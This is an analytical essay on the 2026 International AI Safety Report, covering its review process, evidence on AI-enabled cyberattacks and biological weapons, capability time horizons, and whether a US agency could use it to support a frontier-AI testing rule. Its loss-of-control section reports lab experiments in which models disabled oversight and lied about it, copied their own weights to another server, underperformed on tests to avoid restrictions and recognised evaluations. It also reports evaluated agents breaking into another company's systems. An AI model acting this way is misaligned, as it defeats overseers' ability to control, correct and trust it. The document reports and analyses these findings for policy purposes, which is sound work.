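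According to a UK government press release, practice at bodies such as the IPCC inspired the rules, but the resemblance is limited. IPCC authors have to answer every comment publicly, whereas Bengio and colleagues only had to consider comments and use them "where appropriate", and the 2024 rules don't require anyone to publish the exchange. A judge could therefore find out who reviewed the 2026 edition but probably not what they objected to. The rules also allow sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because the field moves fast. Governments don't approve the text, however, so none could strike out a sentence it disliked.

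A court would probably notice three statements in the opening pages of the 2026 edition:

- The advisory panel "provided technical feedback only".
- The text "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", any other contributor or any government that supported the work.
- It makes no specific policy recommendations.

The last of these is ordinary, since the IPCC doesn't recommend policies either. The disclaimer about views is more unusual. An IARC working group adopts its classification as its own, but nobody, including the man responsible for the 2026 edition, has undertaken to agree with any particular sentence in it. The wording presumably lets people with very different opinions put their names to the project. Because of the disclaimer, an agency should also be careful with the claim in AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025)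 that more than 30 countries and organisations back the report. They nominated advisers and supported the work, but that doesn't mean they accept its findings.

### The missing American

The July 2025 panel list has 30 countries, including the United States, whose nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The 2026 edition lists the same countries except the United States. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also give the number as 29.

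Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so nobody outside the government knows whether officials objected to the content or wanted to avoid another international project. The second explanation is a guess, but a little more likely because the order to leave the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies had come a month before.

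American researchers did not leave. The writers of the 2026 edition include people from Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

### Cyberattacks

The report's firmest claim about severe risks is that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their cyber operations. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "strong evidence" for this. Much of it comes from AI developers, who can see what people ask their models to do, and from security firms. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

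The International AI Safety Report also treats AI's skill at finding flaws in software as established. Its best-known number on this comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the section on cyberattacks, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had introduced into real software, along with some that nobody had planted. The executive summary describes this as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which is a much bigger claim because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The list of key points at the start of the section adds that the agent placed in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams, but the fuller passage on the competition mentions no human teams. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the basic finding, but they show why an agency should quote the body of the report and not the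 summary.

Success in one test often doesn't carry over to another. One system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one. In longer attacks, AI agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish.

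The International AI Safety Report is much less definite about how much harm AI has added. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but the report judges that AI played a limited part in the growth of data theft and that other factors probably mattered more. Better detection could also make attacks look more common. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end, since a company can use the same AI to find a flaw and fix it before an attacker exploits it.

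### Biological and chemical weapons

The established facts about AI and weapons are mostly test scores. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures, and leading models match or beat experts on many other tests of relevant knowledge. Researchers have also used a model trained on biological data to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Of 375 biological AI tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards.

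Finding out whether a novice could turn this help into a weapon is much harder. The obvious experiment is an "uplift study", which compares how well people do when one group gets an AI model and another gets only the internet. Testing this with real weapons would be dangerous and might break national security laws or treaties, so researchers use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria.

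Early uplift studies found little or no effect. Bengio and colleagues warn that these studies are not good evidence of safety because they were small, tested models that are now old and may have used unrepresentative participants. A newer study by Anthropic, which was testing its own products, found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence "mixed" and want larger studies.

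Experts also disagree about what now stops novices from developing a weapon. Some think AI makes this somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Others reply that an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures. Experts also debate whether AI mainly helps novices or saves time for skilled people.

The finding a regulator would most want to quote is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Their inability to rule this out reflects the limits of their tests. OpenAI called its safeguards a "precautionary approach" and said it lacked "definitive evidence", and Anthropic's explanation for Claude Opus 4 was similar. If the solvent panel could not rule out liver damage at 1 part per million, that would be useful to know,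 but it would not show that the damage happens. Still, companies usually want to call their products safe, so their declining to do so is some evidence of risk.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define "loss of control" as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They wrote that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. In their account, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in which it could do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or the power grid.

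The evidence for the first two comes mainly from laboratories. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied files to a new server after researchers told it they were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Some models have also scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

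These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. An instruction like "at all costs" also makes the behaviour more likely. The formaldehyde case had a similar gap between results in rats at high doses and the risk to families in insulated homes. Bengio and colleagues add that when models behave this way in the laboratory, they typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

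A simpler experiment shows how an AI system can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to get the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

The likelihood of losing control of AI is the most disputed question in the 2026 edition. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues give no probability and trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it.

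The International AI Safety Report finds that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. If a model can behave differently in a test, a reassuring result on hacking, virology or another risk is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

### "Very likely", without a scale

Bengio and colleagues use the words "very likely" in a table of cyber threats. Unlike the IPCC, they don't attach a number to them there, or to similar terms in the sections on weapons and loss of control. The 2024 rules don't call for a scale. They ask only that reports state clearly where experts agree, and where and why they don't. A reader has to judge the strength of a claim from the evidence cited for it, which varies a good deal:

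| Wording | Claim | What the authors base it on |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong evidence" | Criminal and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyber operations | Reports by AI developers and security firms |
| "Very likely" | AI contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes | AI can clearly do it, and several sources report such use |
| Developers "could not rule out" | New models might help novices develop biological weapons | Companies' own tests before release, without a definite result |
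| "Most experts agree" | AI cannot carry out multi-day projects independently | A summary table that cites no survey of experts |
| "Some experts" | Loss of control could lead to human extinction | Theoretical arguments and laboratory experiments |

The report's lack of a likelihood scale is not a serious defect in itself, since the National Academies have no shared scale either. But if an agency quoted "very likely" from both the report and the IPCC in a rule, the phrase would mean something different in each quotation.

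### What do the contributors disagree about?

Bengio's senior advisers on the report include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who with him signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Arvind Narayanan is also a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the report's writers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, and that governments should mainly make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them.

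These people could work on the same document partly because it didn't require them to settle the argument. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points". They describe everyone as believing that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary, which few, if any, scientists would dispute.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and better studies could settle it. Several studies have found that programmers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI. Another study found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was speeding them up. Better studies could also settle the dispute over how much AI helps novices with biology.

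The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report sets out four scenarios for 2030, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In one, progress stalls, and in another, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The report calls all four plausible and says there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely.

The International AI Safety Report also cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records, gave 8%. The difference is real but smaller than the public argument about AI would suggest. The dispute over loss of control is also mostly about forecasts, so more experiments on 2025 models would not end it.

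The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so its text shows little of the disagreement about policy. Two people could accept every test score in it and still disagree about which side of the evidence dilemma is worse. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly will worry more about premature rules, while someone who expects rapid progress will worry more about delay.

### Half an hour or 27 hours?

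At the start of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" do some coding tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The 30-minute and 27-hour figures measure different things, so the 54-fold difference between them doesn't show how much AI improved in those nine months.

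Both are "time horizons", a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not measure how long the AI takes.

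The half-hour figure uses a stricter pass mark, an 80% success rate. Even 80% is a loose standard for "reliably", and the International AI Safety Report later says it is probably too low for many professional uses. Elsewhere, its 2026 edition puts the best systems at just over two hours for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, so lowering the pass mark made the horizon about five times longer. The 27-hour figure should be compared with the figure of just over two hours, which gives an increase of about 13 times.

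| Source of the figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2026 edition, using evidence from before December 2025 | Just over 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reported by January 2026 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reported by March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

One figure in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report was already out of date when the report was published. A month earlier, AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, had given a figure for Opus 4.5 that was more than twice as high.

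The later figures are less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra explained that the tasks had become almost too easy to measure the models' abilities, and that METR had often estimated how long the longest tasks would take people instead of timing people doing them. METR has since added much longer tasks, so some of the rise from 12 hours to 27 may come from the change of test.

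Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The improvement Bengio and colleagues highlight, from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, falls largely within the easier range. They may have made the progress of 2025 look more impressive than it was, while the gains since then have come in the range where increases are harder to achieve.

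Even with all these allowances, AI has moved faster than the 2026 edition projected. That edition used a doubling time of seven months and projected that AI would handle software projects lasting hours, at 80% success, by 2027 or 2028. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If task lengths at the two pass marks still differ fivefold, the best models can already do tasks of about five hours at 80% success. Since 27 hours is more than three working days, the statement that AI can't carry out multi-day projects now needs at least a qualification.

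The description of AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others, has held up better than the numbers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

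The section on loss of control is out of date for a different reason. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. (Both companies had reviewed the 2026 edition.) The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. These are essentially the three factors listed in the 2026 edition in February. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and experts still disagree about how likely one is. But an agency could no longer cite the 2026 edition as evidence that such behaviour occurs mainly in the laboratory.

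## Could the AI Safety Report support a US rule on frontier AI?

No federal statute lets an agency make AI developers test their models before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) on 4 December, and Congress has passed none of them. If the Commerce Department issued a testing rule now, a court could strike it down for lack of statutory authority, without considering the AI Safety Report. The report could become useful evidence once a statute exists, but how useful depends a good deal on the statute's wording.

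### What Congress has on the table

The White House already pressures developers without a statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). More recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Companies may comply to stay on good terms with the government. It would be harder to compel a company that refused, because an executive order can't give an agency a power that Congress hasn't given it.

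The department could try to stretch the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring the tests themselves would stretch the Act further than requiring reports did, and since *Loper Bright* a judge would not defer to the department's reading of it.

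California, New York and Illinois have moved faster, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). In the US Senate, negotiators discussed a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a power to block unsafe ones (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

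All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which presumably puts most of the burden on the developer. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside companies and hold models to government safety standards. One sponsor says the bill's emergency power is meant for "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The latest version of the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. A testing rule would therefore fit most easily under the SAFE AI Act, though most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

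### What would an agency have to prove?

An earlier version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, shows what standard of proof an agency might face. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model must also provide help that "is not publicly available". California's statute also uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", according to the copy on Counsel Stack.

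"Foreseeable" is probably close to the Clean Air Act's phrase "may reasonably be anticipated". "Material" is harder to interpret. A judge could let the agency weigh severity as well as probability, as the D.C. Circuit let the EPA do in 2012, or could read the word as setting a minimum probability. A one-in-a-million chance that a model helps to kill 100,000 people amounts to 0.1 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance that it helps to kill 60 amounts to 0.06. The rarer disaster is the larger risk by that measure, but it might not reach the minimum probability.

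Under the July bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce would write rules through the usual notice-and-comment procedure. The bill sets no special standard of proof, so ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review would apply. The rules would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow. A framework has to cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, so the rules might be able to require a specific test. An opponent could argue that the power to set requirements for a framework does not include the power to prescribe a particular experiment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, who supports the bill, helps that argument by calling the rulemaking power "narrow".

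Emergency orders have a different standard. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate", but federal contracting officials use the same phrase when they suspend a contractor. There, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

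### A rule on biological weapons

Suppose Congress instead borrows from the Clean Air Act and tells the Commerce Department to regulate AI models that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public safety. In 2027 the department proposes a rule for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the July bill. Before releasing the model, the developer must test whether it helps people without specialist training make a biological weapon. The developer must run the test with and without the model's safeguards and send the department the results. The rule doesn't forbid release, whatever the results.

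That makes the rule much easier to defend than a ban, which would require evidence that the product is dangerous. To require a test, an agency mainly needs a good reason to investigate. There is a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets the EPA make manufacturers test a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk" if existing data can't settle the question. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit accepted that a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting such a risk was enough. The imaginary AI statute has no separate provision on testing, so a court might want a somewhat stronger basis, but the same reasoning applies.

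The department would need to make five findings, which roughly follow the links that were missing in the benzene and formaldehyde cases.

| Finding | Support in the 2026 edition | Strongest objection | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can help someone make a biological weapon | Leading models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge; several developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Early studies of novices found little or no effect, and an attacker also needs equipment, materials and skill | A large study of novices using current models, run by someone other than the developer |
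| Models above the threshold contribute to the danger | The high test scores come from leading models | An attacker could use the internet, a smaller model or a specialised biological tool | The same tasks given to people with a covered model, a smaller model and a search engine |
| 10²⁶ operations is a sensible threshold | More computing power in training still improves models | Much recent progress comes from techniques applied after the initial training | Scores on biology tests plotted against computing power, with regular updates |
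| Testing reduces the risk | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 after their tests | Models can often tell a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability | Trials in which testers look for an ability that someone has deliberately hidden in a model |
| Developers can comply | 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 | A published framework doesn't show that a company can run these tests, or that there are enough qualified testers | Cost, staff and time per model for each kind of developer |

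The hazard finding would probably survive a challenge even though the evidence about novices is mixed, because mixed evidence about a very large harm is a reason to require testing. The developers' statements that they "could not rule out" the danger also support a testing rule quite well, though they would be weak support for a ban.

The July FRONTIER Act would make the finding on contribution harder, because it excludes help that people can already get elsewhere. The department would have to compare the model with a library or a search engine, and high scores on a virology test don't provide that comparison. Under the imaginary statute, the department could argue that a model adds to the danger if it saves an attacker months of reading, even if every fact was public. The rule would also miss specialised biological tools, which developers generally train with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.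 That gap is a fair criticism but probably wouldn't lead a court to strike down the rule, since the Supreme Court accepted in *Massachusetts* that agencies seldom solve a large problem at once.

The department would have more trouble with the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains come increasingly from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it use more computing power while it answers. The July bill counts the computing power used for refining but not for answering. The threshold could also become outdated quickly. If the computing power needed for a given skill fell by two-thirds a year, a developer who needed 10²⁶ operations today could get the same skill for about 10²⁵ in two years, and the rule would no longer cover that model. An agency that chose 10²⁶ itself would have to explain why it didn't choose 10²⁵. Under the July bill it wouldn't have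 to, because the number is in the statute, but the Under Secretary could only raise that number, not lower it as training became more efficient.

The rule itself blocks nothing, so to show that testing reduces the risk, the department has to explain what happens after a bad result. It could point to the safeguards that developers added in 2025, and to any separate power it has to stop a release. It should also deal openly with the problem of models that recognise tests. One partial solution is to require developers to test a version they have trained to do as well as possible on biology questions. A correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge, even if it can tell that it is being tested, though a wrong answer is less informative.

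Questions about compliance are mostly for accountants and the developers' own staff to answer. The largest companies already run such tests, but a university consortium that trained one big model might have no biosecurity experts. The July bill would have government auditors report every year on whether there are enough independent verifiers, so its sponsors were evidently unsure there would be. The department should collect cost data separately for each kind of developer to avoid repeating OSHA's mistake with dry cleaners and funeral homes.

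### The same rule for loss of control

A rule requiring developers to test whether a model disables oversight, conceals its actions or copies itself to another server would have much less support from the 2026 edition, whose evidence on loss of control comes mainly from laboratory experiments. The department would do better to start with the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and the UN panel's analysis of it. Together with the experiments, these would probably be enough for a finding of danger under the "may reasonably be anticipated" standard.

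The other findings are harder to make. It isn't clear that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are more prone to this behaviour, which may depend more on how developers train a model and what systems they connect it to. A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested is also a bigger problem here than in biology, because these tests measure how the model behaves rather than what it knows. Developers can run the tests, but there is no agreed standard for passing them.

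A rule requiring developers to report incidents would be easier to defend, because the department would only have to show that such incidents happen and that it can't reliably learn about them otherwise. The July bill includes such a duty, but the duty covers deception by a model only if the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The bill's drafters seem to have doubted laboratory evidence, as a judge would.

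### How opponents would attack the report

Companies that opposed either rule would attack the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report as well as the findings. Whether they succeeded would depend partly on what evidence the statute requires. A "may reasonably be anticipated" standard requires the least, and "foreseeable and material" probably requires a little more. A "significant risk" test, like the one in the Benzene case, requires some estimate of the size of the risk. An "imminent" standard requires evidence about a particular model now.

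Opponents would probably start with the report's disclaimers about whose views it represents. The department could reply that it is using the report as evidence for its own judgment, as the EPA used the IPCC's reports, and that the quality of a study of novices doesn't depend on who endorses the summary. This reply works under all four wordings. The disclaimers would cause serious trouble only under a law like the Yucca Mountain statute, which required rules "based upon and consistent with" a panel's findings, because opponents could then ask whose findings the report contains.

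The lack of confidence grades matters more. The department can grade each finding itself and give its reasons. But a judge could not tell from a grade how big the risk is, and Bengio and colleagues give no probability for a loss of control. Under a significant-risk test, the rule would fail unless the department produced its own estimate. To estimate the risk from biological weapons, the department would have to multiply several guesses, such as how many people want to attempt an attack and how many of them would fail only for lack of advice. The range would probably start near zero, as it did in the formaldehyde case.

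Opponents would also point out that the contributors disagree, but they disagree mostly about forecasts and policy, and a testing rule doesn't depend on who is right. The department does have to answer two contributors, Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for making society more resilient instead of trying to control models. For biology, an obvious alternative is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. If the department never considered this, the rule could fail under *State Farm* for the same reason the repeal of the airbag rule did. The disagreement would be much more damaging to an emergency order about loss of control, because the Secretary could hardly call the risk imminent based on a report whose contributors disagree about whether it will ever arise.

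Much of the evidence comes from the companies that the rule would cover. Several of them reported that they couldn't show their models were safe, so the usual worry that company data makes a product look safe is less of a concern here. A developer would also find it awkward to tell a court that its own published tests were worthless. The data still isn't neutral, because a company may gain from making its model sound powerful, or from a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The department should ask outsiders to repeat the most important tests.

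A more serious problem is that developers keep some of this evidence secret, often for good reasons. Nobody should publish a list of the questions that best help a person make a pathogen. But if the rule depended on one confidential study and commenters had only its conclusion, a court could strike down the rule under *Portland Cement*, whichever of the four wordings Congress had used. The department could publish a redacted version, let qualified outsiders examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and make sure the public evidence alone was enough to support the rule. The July FRONTIER Act might make this problem worse, because it would exempt the verifiers' reports to the department from freedom-of-information requests, although developers would have to publish redacted copies. The department could then know much more about the risk than it could put in a public record.

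The AI Safety Report's foreign origin is a weaker objection than it sounds. The British government owns the copyright, but Texas and Virginia made a similar complaint about the IPCC and lost. Foreign origin would raise a constitutional problem only if Congress made future editions binding. The US refusal to sign the 2026 edition is more awkward, because the American nominee in 2025 worked at the Commerce Department, which would write the rule. If the department's files contain scientific objections to earlier drafts, the department would be unwise to ignore them.

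If the department issued a rule in 2027, the evidence in the 2026 edition would be more than a year old. That may help the department on capabilities, because models have improved and the old scores probably understate what they can do. But developers have changed their safeguards, and tests that worked in 2025 may not work now. The department can add newer studies to the report, as the EPA did when it supplemented its 2019 review of fine particles, and ask for comments on them. That would fix the problem under "may reasonably be anticipated" and probably under "foreseeable and material". It would not be enough for an emergency order. Under the July bill, the Secretary could renew an order only on a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal", and the 2026 edition can't supply facts about a model released later.

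### What goes in the record?

When the department proposes the rule, it should put the whole 2026 edition in the public docket, not just a link. The Open Government Licence allows this for most of the text. The department should also include the primary studies that the rule depends on, such as the virology test and the studies of novices, in enough detail for commenters to check the methods. A separate memo should explain how the authors worked, who reviewed the drafts, what the department verified for itself and where it disagrees with the report. The EPA's similar work on the IPCC was a major reason it won in 2012. If an important new study appears after the comment period, the department should invite comments on it before issuing the rule.

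The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in December 2000 as part of a spending bill, would also apply. It requires agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information they disseminate, and to let affected people ask for corrections. Guidelines from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require more transparency about data and methods when the information is influential. An agency that cites someone else's report still has these duties, at least if it presents the report's contents as its own view.

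A developer could therefore file a request to correct, for example, the claim that an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". It probably couldn't sue if the department refused. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that the Act gives private parties no legal right to correct information, and most courts have agreed. But the request and the refusal could become part of the rulemaking record, where a judge would notice an unreasonable refusal.

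The OMB's December 2004 peer-review bulletin is more demanding. Agencies must have influential scientific information peer reviewed before they disseminate it. Stricter rules apply to a scientific assessment that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. The first US rule on AI and biological weapons would surely meet one of those descriptions, whatever it cost. The reviewers of such an assessment must be independent of the agency, which must publish their report and respond to it. The rule's record must also contain a certificate explaining how the agency complied.

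The bulletin lets an agency skip a new review if the earlier one was adequate, and it generally presumes this for the main findings of the National Academies, but not for the AI Safety Report. Many specialists reviewed the report, but some of them represented the companies it assesses, and the department could not easily show a judge what the reviewers objected to. The sensible course is for the department to write a technical document of perhaps 60 pages on the five findings and have half a dozen experts without ties to developers review it. This would take a few months and would also give the department better evidence that it made its own judgment.

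President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, of 23 May 2025, also requires agencies to use science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. The White House science office issued guidance a month later, and agencies then had to report on how they would carry it out. The order still appears to be in force, but the next president could revoke it by executive order, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

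The 2026 edition would do well on uncertainty, because Bengio and colleagues are candid about it. Reproducibility is harder, because nobody outside the company can repeat a test on a model that the developer has withdrawn, or on a version without safeguards that it never released. The order also restricts the use of "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. Its example is a climate scenario with very high emissions, and opponents would describe a pandemic caused by a home-made pathogen in the same way. The department could answer that "may reasonably be anticipated" is a precautionary standard set by Congress, and that an executive order can't override a statute.

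Both the bulletin and the order state that they create no rights enforceable in court. The White House can still enforce both documents, because it normally reviews major rules before agencies publish them. It could block a rule that ignored either document at that stage, so the rule might never reach a court.

### Two ways to write the finding

A finding that the department could probably defend would look something like this:

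> The Department finds that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may reasonably be anticipated to help people without specialist training make biological weapons. We have high confidence that leading models can answer expert questions about laboratory methods. We have low confidence that this help would enable a novice to succeed, because early studies found little or no effect, while a later study by a developer found that models without safeguards helped substantially. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report calls this evidence mixed. We reviewed the main studies ourselves and agree. We have not estimated the probability of an attack. We require testing because the possible harm is very large, the existing studies cannot settle the question, and the tests would cost little compared with training a model. Commenters objected that models can recognise tests. We agree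 that a test may miss a dangerous ability, so developers must also test a version without safeguards that they have trained to perform as well as possible. In the next two sections, we explain our choice of threshold and why screening DNA orders would not be enough.

Opponents would quote its admission of "low confidence" about novices. Under this statute, the admission does little harm and protects the department from the charge that it overstated the science. Under a significant-risk test, the department would probably lose the case because of the sentence about not estimating the probability.

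The department could not defend this version:

> Over 100 independent experts and 30 governments have established that frontier AI enables novices to build biological weapons. The leading companies admit that their models pose this danger. An attack is therefore very likely unless developers test their models, and the tests in this rule will prevent one. The Department adopts the findings of the International AI Safety Report.

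The first two sentences overstate what the experts, governments and companies agreed to. The 2026 edition doesn't support calling an attack "very likely", and a test can't prevent one unless somebody acts on the result. If the department simply adopted the findings, it would also invite the charge of rubber-stamping, which the EPA avoided in 2012. Even if every sentence about biology were true, the paragraph gives no reason for choosing 10²⁶ operations and doesn't mention what the tests would cost.

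## Would another AI panel or another legal system serve better?

In a US court, the AI Safety Report's main weaknesses would be its disclaimers, its lack of confidence grades, and the secrecy of its reviewers' comments and much of the developers' data. It also goes out of date within months. Other panels avoid some of these problems, and European law already gives one of them a formal role in regulating AI.

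### The United Nations panel

The closest alternative is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN body that examined the Hugging Face break-in. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms and come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

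Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, which passed 117 to 2 (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026), though two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American. If the Commerce Department cited the panel, opponents would ask why it trusted a body that the United States had voted against. The department could answer that it had checked the panel's evidence itself, which is what mattered to the D.C. Circuit when it reviewed the EPA's reliance on the IPCC.

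Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the European Union's scientific panel on AI. An agency that cited both panels and the AI Safety Report would have fewer than three independent opinions. The EPA's three climate sources were not fully independent either.

### What the UN report adds

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) covers far more than safety, including jobs, health care, education, human rights and the thousands of languages that AI models handle badly. The panel's members wrote it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

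The report shows signs of this haste. One passage states that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women, while another limits a similar claim to deepfake pornography, which is probably the intended claim. An agency would have to check a report like this at least as carefully as the AI Safety Report.

The UN report has one clear advantage, which is that its panel takes responsibility for the content. The panel calls it a "broad consensus", although no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous". If an opponent asks whose finding an agency is citing, the agency can name the panel. An agency citing the AI Safety Report can't give that answer because of the report's disclaimers.

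The panel expresses uncertainty more crudely than the IPCC does. It relies mostly on ordinary words such as "may" and "likely", along with a list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

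The list also includes the use of AI by terrorists or criminals to make biological weapons. The panel says AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". In 2003, the EPA quoted the words "poorly understood" from a climate report to explain why it would not regulate greenhouse gases. For the testing rule in the last section, the passage would help the department show that there is something to investigate, but would do little to show how large the danger is. The panel would also be a poor source on government weapons programmes, because its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

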